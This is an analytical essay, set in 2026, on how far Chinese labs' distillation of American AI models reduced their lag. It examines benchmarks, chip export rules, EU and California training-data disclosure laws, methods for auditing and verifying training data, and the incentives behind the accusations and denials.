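The lag in months may not have grown between July and October. In July, K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about twelve weeks earlier. K3.1 Pro was about eight weeks behind the frontier by Raschka's measure when Artificial Analysis first scored it in October. These figures come from different indexes, so the difference between them means little, but they don't suggest that the lag suddenly grew. It has grown since October because Moonshot has not released anything better. The lag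 may well be longer on private agentic tasks, but we can't tell whether it has grown there without a matching figure for July.

The gap in points had other causes. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models between July and November. Qi also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because Anthropic uses AI heavily in its own research. If the frontier gains 1.9 points a month and a follower gains 1, the gap grows by almost a point a month even if the follower has unlimited access to teacher models. Faster progress at the frontier can't fully explain the gap, though, since K3 came close nine months after the acceleration began.

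The lag also normally fluctuates. Epoch AI found that it has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023. A follower looks stronger just after its own release than just after a rival's, and in late November the American labs had released most recently.

The new chip rule came too late to explain the gap. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later"), it took effect on November 19 and requires a license to supply chips to a data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. The rule should matter a great deal for the next models, because overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to developing K3.

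Losing access to American models therefore explains little of the gap reported by late November. It may explain more of the gap in 2027, but by then the chip rule will also have slowed the same labs.

### The first reported delays

The best evidence that the crackdown on distillation has hurt a lab is a Reuters report about Z.ai, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter said it missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

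So lost access accounts for part of a delay of one or two months so far. This is the closest evidence to a direct observation of the time distillation saves, and it is much less than the 9 to 12 months Chhabra's podcast remarks imply. But the figure comes from one anonymous person, covers only the first months of a partial cutoff, and would not capture a model that came out on time but weaker. Meanwhile, on November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

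Moonshot's main worry seems to be chips. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. KIberblick estimates that Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If Moonshot released nothing better in between, the delay would add six months to its lag, none of it due to distillation.

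Moonshot also still has teachers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Any setback it suffers would therefore measure how much better Claude and GPT are as teachers than Gemini and Meta's models. Its search for replacements suggests that it expects distillation to remain useful.

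Forecasts already attribute a wider gap to several causes at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and lists export controls and the distillation crackdown among the reasons. If that happens, the accusers will be able to credit the crackdown and the skeptics the export controls, unless someone has collected the data to separate the two effects.

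### Data that could separate teachers from chips

The two measures don't affect every lab in the same way:

| | Lost overseas chips | Kept its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lost American teachers | Moonshot, Z.ai | A distilling lab that trains on Chinese chips |
| Had no teacher to lose | ByteDance | Microsoft |

ByteDance is the most useful comparison for Moonshot and Z.ai because it has reportedly trained its flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, so the chip rule should hurt it too. If ByteDance's lag grows by three months over the next year and Moonshot's grows by seven, losing access to the models it distills from could explain Moonshot's extra four months. But ByteDance has also pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, so it may cope with the rule better than Moonshot does. To adjust for that, researchers would need to know roughly how many chip-hours each lab lost.

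They would also need scores for every lab's best models, including those from before the crackdown, on a set of private tests that stays the same all year. Agentic coding should have its own score. Where a lab publishes its base model, researchers should test that too, because a chip shortage would hurt both pretraining and post-training, while losing a teacher model should mostly hurt post-training.

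Providers would have to report how many distillation exchanges still get through each month. Counts from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would miss Moonshot's move to other teacher models, so Google and Meta would have to report theirs too. If a lab's distillation traffic fell by 90% and its progress hardly slowed, that would be strong evidence for the skeptics, provided the lab wasn't still training on replies it had stored earlier.

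Even with all this, there are very few labs to compare. Suppose each lab's lag moves by about two months a year for unpredictable reasons. With five distilling labs and only ByteDance as a control, the standard error of the estimate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{2^2}{1}} \approx 2.2 \text{ months}$$

An effect would have to exceed about four months to stand out clearly. With four abstaining labs instead of one, the threshold would fall to a little under three months. The comparison could therefore detect an effect as large as the 9 to 12 months in Chhabra's podcast remarks, if most of it appeared within a year, but it could not distinguish a one-month effect from a three-month one.

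## Training-data disclosure, audits and other compelled evidence

With so few labs to compare, outsiders may never learn from benchmark scores and release dates how much distillation helped. The accused labs probably know much more, because their files record what they trained on and may record how much each dataset improved a model. Some laws already require developers to publish part of this information, but no existing law requires them to estimate how much they gained from a rival's outputs.

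### The European Union's training summary

Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule also applies to foreign companies and open-weight models. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect.

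On the Commission's form, a developer must state whether it trained the model on another model's outputs, including AI feedback during reinforcement learning. If so, it must name each general-purpose model it used that is on the market. A lab that distilled Claude would therefore have to name Claude in a public document.

But a lab could learn a lot from Claude without having to name it. The synthetic-data section excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data, which Lambert thinks is most of what distillers do. If a lab buys conversations that a reseller saved from its ordinary customers, the lab can arguably report them as a private third-party dataset, which it only has to describe in general terms. And if a lab trains on the outputs of its own earlier model, it only has to name that model, even if that model learned from Claude.

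The form also reveals almost nothing about quantities. Developers choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They don't have to state what share came from each source or at which stage of training they used it. A lab that trained on 4 billion tokens of Claude's replies could give the same answers as one that trained on 400 billion. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the Commission for accepting such broad ranges.

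Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether a company trained on specific content, so a false answer about Claude could easily go unnoticed unless someone else supplied the evidence.

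### What the labs have filed

At first the leading labs largely ignored the rule. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 and gave its section on synthetic data 9% for transparency. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 on a great deal of synthetic data, so that section should have been among the most informative.

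Filings increased once the AI Office could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on August 7 that only one of the summaries found so far came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By early December, the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covered 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. It listed none from Alibaba or Moonshot, the labs with the two highest counts in Anthropic's September report. Either lab may have published a summary that the group missed, since the group found many summaries very hard to locate.

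MiniMax's filing is the most useful for this dispute, because five months earlier Anthropic had attributed more than 13 million exchanges to the company. *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that MiniMax generated synthetic data for its M3 model with its own models, including MiniMax-M2.7, and names no other company's model.

If MiniMax trained M3 directly on Claude's replies, MiniMax's answer is false. But the answer could be true even if much of M3's ability came from Claude, because MiniMax might have trained M2.7 on Claude's replies and then used M2.7 to write examples for M3. In a different section, MiniMax also mentions that its "suppliers" produce customized synthetic data. The Commission wants such data reported in the synthetic-data section, where MiniMax would have to name the models its suppliers used.

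The AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) nevertheless gives the filing 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data. That score reflects how clearly and fully MiniMax filled in the form. The graders could not compare the answers with the training data.

The tracker gives DeepSeek's summary for V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. American companies also give vague answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gets a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, so a poor grade is not a sign that a lab is hiding distillation.

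### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires even less detail about synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that it applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. The law therefore covers a Chinese lab that offers its chatbot there. Developers had to post documentation on their websites by January 1, 2026, and must do so for each later release. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft operation and national defense.

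Conventus Law advises developers to record the source, owner, size and collection period of each dataset, and whether they used synthetic data. But a developer can disclose that it used synthetic data without naming the model that generated it. Developers publish these disclosures on their own sites, and no state register shows which Chinese labs have complied. The law sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

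AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. Conventus argues that forcing a company to reveal them might violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. If California demanded enough detail to show how much a lab had distilled, it would probably face a lawsuit on those grounds.

### Papers, patents and job notices

Chinese researchers and companies have voluntarily disclosed some of their distillation. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents. According to AsiaOne, the review found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies have written software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

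In one of the papers, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to write such plans itself. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

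These papers are better proof of distillation than a provider's account records because the researchers themselves describe what they did. Alibaba's staff report training Qwen models on GPT-4's replies, so nobody has to infer it from payment details.

The papers are much less informative about the leading Chinese models. Most of the examples Reuters describes involve small student models, and the teachers are often old. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. A lab that used fraudulent accounts to train its flagship would be very unlikely to publish the details. The review also can't show what share of Chinese AI projects depend on American models, since we don't know how many comparable projects don't use them.

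The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. A factory could follow this advice by distilling DeepSeek into a small model that inspects parts, which would have no effect on the American lead.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team pay once for an expensive answer and use it many times. This explains why distillation would appeal to a lab with few chips, but not how much time it saves.

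### Stock-exchange filings and lawsuits

MiniMax and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong, where a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. An explicit statement in a filing about how a lab used American models would therefore be stronger evidence than a remark to a journalist. But both companies listed in January 2026, a month before Anthropic's first accusations, so their prospectuses came too early to include a response.

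Financial accounts are unlikely to reveal distillation either, because it costs so little. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had a 9,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, priced at $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million reply tokens, the total would be about $550,000. A lab that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research could include this under computing costs without investors noticing.

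Lawsuits can force companies to reveal far more. In a June 2025 ruling on a group of authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, a judge described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. By contrast, the AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026 that none of the EU summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models also came from a court case.

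A trade-secret case might produce an estimate in months. American courts often limit the remedy for a stolen secret to the defendant's "head start", the time the defendant would otherwise have needed to develop or discover the secret. That is very close to the definition of months erased. Both sides would hire experts to estimate the head start, and each could challenge the other's assumptions.

However, a provider might struggle to convince a court that replies it sells to the public are secret. It could more easily sue a lab for breaking its terms of use. That case could end without anyone estimating the head start, and a settlement would probably keep the evidence private.

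### What an auditor would need

An auditor with full access to a lab could estimate the months much more directly. The most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of training data, with sources | How much text came from a rival's model, directly or through suppliers | Whether the text helped |
| Training recipes, including those of earlier models | Where the lab used the text, and which later models learned from it indirectly | Whether another recipe would have worked |
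| Internal ablations | How much worse a model was without the text | Gains that built up over several generations |
| Spending on outside models and expert data | What substitutes cost, and whether the lab tried them | Replies the lab got without paying |
| Project schedules and failed runs | Whether the text ended a delay | How long the delay would otherwise have lasted |

Labs' internal ablations may be the best existing evidence on how much distillation helps. In these tests, a lab trains smaller models on different mixtures of data, usually before it commits thousands of chips to a flagship model. A lab that collected millions of Claude's replies had a strong reason to check whether they helped, since training on a new teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse. Such a test would use the lab's own base model, data and training method, which outsiders can't reproduce.

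Suppose a lab fine-tuned one trial model on Claude's replies and another on the best replies from its own earlier model. If the difference between their scores would be the same in the flagship, dividing it by the frontier models' average monthly gain in score would give the number of months distillation saved.

An auditor relying on such results could still underestimate how much distillation helped. Labs run these trials to find the best mixture of training data, so they often remove only one dataset at a time. If a lab has two sets of Claude's coding replies, removing either might lower the model's score by half a point, while removing both lowers it by three. The trials would also miss any benefit that the lab's earlier models had passed on.

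A lab that chose which ablations to release would pick those in which American models helped least. The auditor should ask for the complete log of training jobs and select the relevant ablations itself. It could also ask the lab to rerun one at a larger size, without any text from American models. Former employees could help identify the ablations that mattered.

### Proving which data a model learned from

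An audit of this kind assumes that the lab hands over its real data inventory. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check this. The lab gives a trusted verifier its training data in the order it was used, its code and settings, and its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier then tests whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

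The cheapest of the tests relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Let $L(d, W)$ be the error of checkpoint $W$ on a piece of text $d$, and let $\bar{L}(W)$ be its average error on similar text that the lab kept out of training. The memorization score is

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$$

Suppose the average error is 3.0 throughout. Just before the model trains on a page, its error there is also 3.0, so the score is zero. Just after, the error is 2.9 and the score is 0.1, and the score then falls slowly over later checkpoints. If the score doesn't jump when the lab says it used the page, the lab's account may be false. Choi and colleagues found this jump and slow decline in GPT-2 and in other models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they sampled 1% of the data, their new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

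A dishonest lab might instead look for a second, innocent dataset that produces the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that the lab derive the model's random starting values and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing even one character in the dataset would change the order completely. The lab has to do this before training starts, so the safeguard can't be added to Kimi K3 now.

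The method is weakest against data that the lab doesn't declare, which is the main concern with distillation. The memorization test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. The verifier can instead rerun a segment of the training on the declared data and check whether the model reaches the next checkpoint. In one experiment, this exposed undeclared code equal to 5% of the data in a segment. But retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can check only a few segments.

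Suppose there are 18 segments and the verifier retrains three at random. If the lab added undeclared text to nine of them, the verifier has a 90% chance of picking at least one. If the lab added it to only one, the chance is 17%. A large addition to one segment would also cause a suspicious jump in the model's parameters, but a modest one might escape notice.

Fine-tuning is easier to check because it takes so little computing that an auditor could rerun the entire stage. Reinforcement learning is much harder to check, because the student model generates its training data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to it. A lab could therefore hide its use of Claude as a grader during reinforcement learning.

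Even a perfect proof would identify the training text without showing who or what wrote it. A lab could declare Claude's replies as "internal synthetic data" and pass every test. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the declared dataset with Anthropic's records of Claude's replies. The companies could submit digital fingerprints of their text to avoid showing each other the data itself, but exact fingerprints would miss any reply the lab had paraphrased.

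Labs are also reluctant to show outsiders their data and models. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust to control access to public training data, raises this objection to a similar proof. Choi and colleagues suggest using a secure cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from other networks. They considered cryptography, which could in principle prove what a lab trained on without revealing the data, far too slow in practice.

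*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes research on proofs of training data as being at an early stage, and notes that developers usually make general claims that nobody can verify, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MiniMax's 2026 filing still makes claims of this kind.

### Who could open a lab's files

The EU's AI Office is probably the regulator best placed to demand more from a Chinese lab. Besides the public summary, Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, including the provenance of their training data, and to give it to the Office on request. Some open-weight models are exempt, though not the most powerful ones. The Office could ask MiniMax which models its suppliers used. But it would be checking compliance with EU law, so it would have little reason to estimate how much of an American lead MiniMax had erased. A lab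 that found the request too intrusive could also leave the EU market.

An American court could order a Chinese company to produce its training records, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without the government's approval. The company might prefer to lose the case than hand over the records. A court would have more influence over a lab with a subsidiary or assets in the United States.

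Customers also have some influence over what labs disclose. MiniMax explains in its *Terms & Policy* that it publishes its training summary to support customers who want to use its models in the EU. A large customer could also demand an outside audit or a contractual guarantee that a model contains no unlawfully obtained outputs. But customers mostly want to avoid legal trouble, and they don't need to know how many months a lab saved by distilling.

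Chinese regulators have the easiest access to this evidence. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI has a chapter on training data, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. But the regulators are unlikely to share evidence that supports American accusations. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

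A bilateral agreement could give inspectors from both countries access to a secure cluster like the one Choi and colleagues describe. China would probably demand equal access to American labs, which guard their training methods closely. A narrower deal might be easier to reach. For example, a Chinese lab accused of distillation could let a neutral expert run one ablation on the lab's computers and publish only the difference in scores.

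### What intelligence agencies may know

American intelligence agencies may already have some of these records. They could have intercepted messages between a lab's researchers, recruited someone inside it, or obtained a copy of its training plans. They can also combine reports from several American providers, each of which sees only its own traffic. An internal message about how much worse a trial model performed when trained without Claude's replies would be more useful than many more logged exchanges.

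So far the agencies have published conclusions without this kind of evidence. Their September advisory didn't explain how they concluded that distillation had shortened Chinese companies' development timelines. They may have seen a lab's internal tests, or they may have relied mostly on what Anthropic and OpenAI told them. If they relied mostly on those two companies, the advisory adds little to the companies' own claims.

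Outsiders can't easily find out which it was. If the agencies published an intercepted document, the lab could work out how they had obtained it and close the leak. Secrecy also protects weak analysis, because the accused company can't point out that a document was out of date or described a trial the lab later abandoned.

Congress's intelligence committees can review classified evidence, but few of their members could evaluate an ablation study. The government could give security clearances to a small group of AI researchers who have no ties to the accusing companies. These researchers could report whether the evidence includes a lab's own measurements, how large the tested models were, and what range of estimates, in months, the results support. They could do this without naming the lab or revealing how the agencies got the documents.

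## What accusers and accused gain from their claims

The labs and agencies with the best evidence on distillation also have the most to gain or lose from what people believe about it.

### American companies

In its February announcement, Anthropic openly defended export controls on chips, arguing that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls don't work. Anthropic defends the controls on security grounds, but it would also profit from them because they hold back its competitors.

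Price competition also gives American companies an interest in making these claims. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that developers had used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 straight weeks on OpenRouter, a service that lets them choose among many companies' models. An American company would also rather blame copying for a shrinking lead than admit that a rival with fewer chips had better engineers.

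Anthropic is also selling shares. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and on October 26 it published the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns investors that distillation could make its models less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper products. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

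The share sale gives Anthropic mixed incentives. Blaming distillation makes cheap rivals look less impressive, but if rivals can copy a model within months, Anthropic's research is worth less to investors. Anthropic benefits most from saying that distillation does great damage and that Anthropic can stop it, though both claims could be true. It has made the first in Chhabra's 18-month estimate and the second in its October statement that new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by at least 90%.

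Anthropic also has a reason not to alarm US officials too much. Zhou reports that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic suspended access for all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

### Chinese labs

Moonshot has a strong financial interest in its reputation for original work. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that in July the company was preparing to list in Hong Kong and raising money at a valuation that could exceed $30 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million. Investors who pay that price expect the company to keep producing excellent models, and they might pay much less if they thought the next one depended on access to Claude.

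An admission could also bring lawsuits and sanctions. Shen reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "a heist". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits the day after its February accusations. A confession would make such a lawsuit easier to win.

An accusation alone may do a lab less harm. MiniMax had been listed in Hong Kong for six weeks when Anthropic accused it of distillation. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that its shares rose 5.5% the next morning, after falling more than 13% the day before. Investors may have disbelieved Anthropic, already assumed that MiniMax was distilling, or thought the distillation did the company no harm, but one morning's trading isn't enough to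 tell which.

### Governments

American officials who support chip controls have to explain why Chinese labs are still only months behind, and distillation is a convenient explanation. They may also want a grievance to use in negotiations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the September dispute over the agencies' advisory came before planned talks between the two countries.

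China's government wants to protect its companies from sanctions. Chen and Li report that its commerce ministry called the advisory groundless, but also described distillation as a common, neutral technique and threatened countermeasures. The defense of distillation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the advisory is groundless, because it would be unnecessary if the six accused companies had not distilled American models. In its reported remarks, the ministry does not say that they hadn't.

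The ministry had already made a counter-accusation in July. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported it five days after Kratsios accused Moonshot. The ministry had an obvious motive for raising the subject then, but American developers do build on Chinese open models, as Hsiao also reports.

### Commentators

Lambert and Millidge both doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. Both have also worked at organizations that train models on other models' outputs, so a broad crackdown on distillation could make their work harder. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model builders worried about providers' terms of service until 2024, although no provider took action against the smaller groups. He discloses that he uses synthetic data himself, so readers can take that interest into account.

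Nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. The startups want good models at low prices, so they would presumably say the same whether distillation had erased one month of the American lead or ten.

Chip sellers such as Nvidia would earn more in China without export controls. They could argue that the controls achieve little either because Chinese engineers will catch up regardless, which supports the skeptics, or because distillation lets labs get around a chip shortage. We can't infer from their interest which estimate of distillation's effect they should prefer.

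Government testing institutes have no models to sell, but they depend on the labs for early access and might hesitate to publish results that embarrass them. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls.

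### What each side leaves out

Accusers have mostly published the numbers that are safest for them. A count of 16 million exchanges sounds large whatever the accused labs did with them. A measured effect might be small, and publishing it could help distillers work out how many exchanges they need.

The counts can also be hard to compare. In February, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 accounts to three labs in total. In July, Seth reports, Chhabra said Anthropic was shutting down accounts that facilitated distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Both figures could be right, since resellers constantly open new accounts and Chhabra may have been counting more kinds of account. But without a definition of what was counted, the figures don't show whether distillation grew or Anthropic started counting differently.

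The accused labs tend to issue broad denials rather than publish inventories of their training data. The lack of an inventory is weak evidence of distillation, because even a lab that never distilled a rival would be reluctant to publish one. An inventory could reveal the lab's methods and expose it to copyright claims, which can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, Lichtenberg reports.

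### Suspicious dates

Many of the claims came at convenient moments:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 and 23 | Google, then Anthropic, report campaigns against their models | Washington was debating tighter chip controls |
| June 25 | Reuters reports Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba | Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus on June 1 |
| July 15 | Chhabra estimates the lead without distillation | Congress was preparing chip-control bills |
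| July 22 | Kratsios accuses Moonshot | Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 and was preparing to list |
| September 8 | American agencies publish their advisory | The United States and China were planning talks |
| September 30 | OpenAI accuses Moonshot | Four weeks earlier, Chinese media had reported Moonshot's listing application |

The February disclosures look especially well coordinated, though the companies might simply have noticed similar attacks at about the same time. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes Google's report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI sent its memo to the House committee the same month.

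There are so many relevant events that coincidences are likely. Suppose 20 bills, summits, major releases and share-sale announcements fall on random dates in a year. The chance that a disclosure on a random date comes within two weeks of at least one of them is

$$1 - e^{-20 \times 4/52} \approx 79\%$$

An overlap therefore proves almost nothing by itself. The events can also have a common cause. Kimi K3's success drew the attention of American officials and made it a good time for Moonshot to sell shares.

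A long delay between discovery and disclosure deserves more attention because it gives the accuser time to choose a date. OpenAI says it stopped the suspicious activity on July 28, but it didn't accuse Moonshot until September 30, nine weeks later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By then, The Information had already reported Moonshot's application to list in Hong Kong (*Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). OpenAI might have waited for a damaging moment, or its investigation might have taken nine weeks. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, but its February announcement doesn't include the date of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic waited to publish.

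### How much a self-interested claim is worth

An interest doesn't make a claim false. It makes the speaker likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true, so the claim gives listeners less information. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{said})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{said})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{said} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{said} \mid \text{false})}$$

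Suppose an accuser has a 95% chance of saying that distillation helped a lot if it did, and an 80% chance of saying so if it didn't. A listener who thought the claim was 50% likely beforehand should now think it 54% likely. The accusation is therefore weak evidence for the claim, and a flat denial from an accused lab is likewise weak evidence against it.

A statement against the speaker's interest can change a listener's belief much more than a self-serving one. Suppose an accuser would report light use by a famous rival 90% of the time if it had seen light use, and 5% of the time if it had seen heavy use. A listener who thought light use was 50% likely should raise that to about 95% after hearing such a report.

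Specific claims that others can check also deserve more weight, because a speaker who invents them risks being caught. Silence counts against a speaker when an honest answer would be easy to give, but it means little when an answer would reveal trade secrets or when a newspaper asked for comment only hours before publishing.

#### Anthropic's count for DeepSeek

Anthropic reported only about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek was the best known of the three accused labs, and Lambert thinks that is why Anthropic named it first. A large number would have made a much better headline, so the small one is probably an honest account of what Anthropic saw, though DeepSeek's actual use could have been higher.

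#### Chhabra's estimate of the lead

Chhabra's claim that America could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation does poorly by these rules. It supports the tighter controls that Anthropic was urging, and Chhabra gave no method that others could check. Anthropic may have private data to support the estimate, but Chhabra could have explained in a sentence or two how it was reached without revealing any secrets. The estimate should make a neutral reader only slightly more confident that distillation has a large effect.

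Lambert's concession that distillation might save "a few months on a specific domain" deserves more weight because it goes against both his argument and his interest as an open-model builder. He didn't measure the effect, though, so the estimate is still a judgment.

#### Moonshot's dates

Randy Xian's defense of Kimi K3 served his employer's interests, but it contained dates that anyone could check. Fable 5's suspension in June probably explains why he dated its release to July 1 rather than June 9. If customers got the model back on July 1, they had access for only part of the five weeks before K3's release, which makes his argument stronger than it looks from the launch date.

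But Xian answered only the accusation about Fable 5. Moonshot could have added that it didn't train K3 on outputs from any version of Claude, which would take one sentence and reveal nothing about its methods. It apparently hasn't, and this counts modestly against it, though lawyers may advise a company preparing to list its shares to say as little as possible, even if the denial would be true.

#### Musk's two statements

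Musk is a more reliable witness on some occasions than on others. Chen and Zhang report that when Anthropic accused the Chinese labs in February, he wrote that Anthropic itself had stolen data "at massive scale" and paid "multi-billion dollar settlements". He runs a competitor, and the settlement they cite was for $1.5 billion.

Musk's sworn admission about xAI in April deserves more trust because it hurt his own company. But the word "partially" doesn't specify how much xAI used OpenAI's models (Bernama, *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models*, 2026). Witnesses rarely concede more than they have to, so even a reliable admission may understate the use.

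### Making the claims easier to believe

The accusers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could start by all reporting tokens of new text and using the same definition of a suspicious account, so that none of them could make its case look stronger by choosing a convenient unit. Chinese labs could agree on a similar form for reporting outside data, with separate entries for cleaning, grading and example answers. An outside reviewer would still have to inspect a sample of the records, because any lab could fill in the form dishonestly.

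Both sides could also publish predictions before the results are known. Suppose an accuser gives an 80% chance that the best Chinese model will be more than ten months behind at the end of 2027 if providers block at least 90% of distillation, and a skeptic gives 20%. A standard penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the lag exceeds ten months, the accuser's penalty is 0.04 and the skeptic's is 0.64. If it doesn't, the penalties are reversed.

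The two sides would have to choose the tests in advance and agree on who decides whether the providers blocked 90%. Each should also state the lag it expects from the loss of chips alone, so that neither can later attribute the result to whichever cause suits it.
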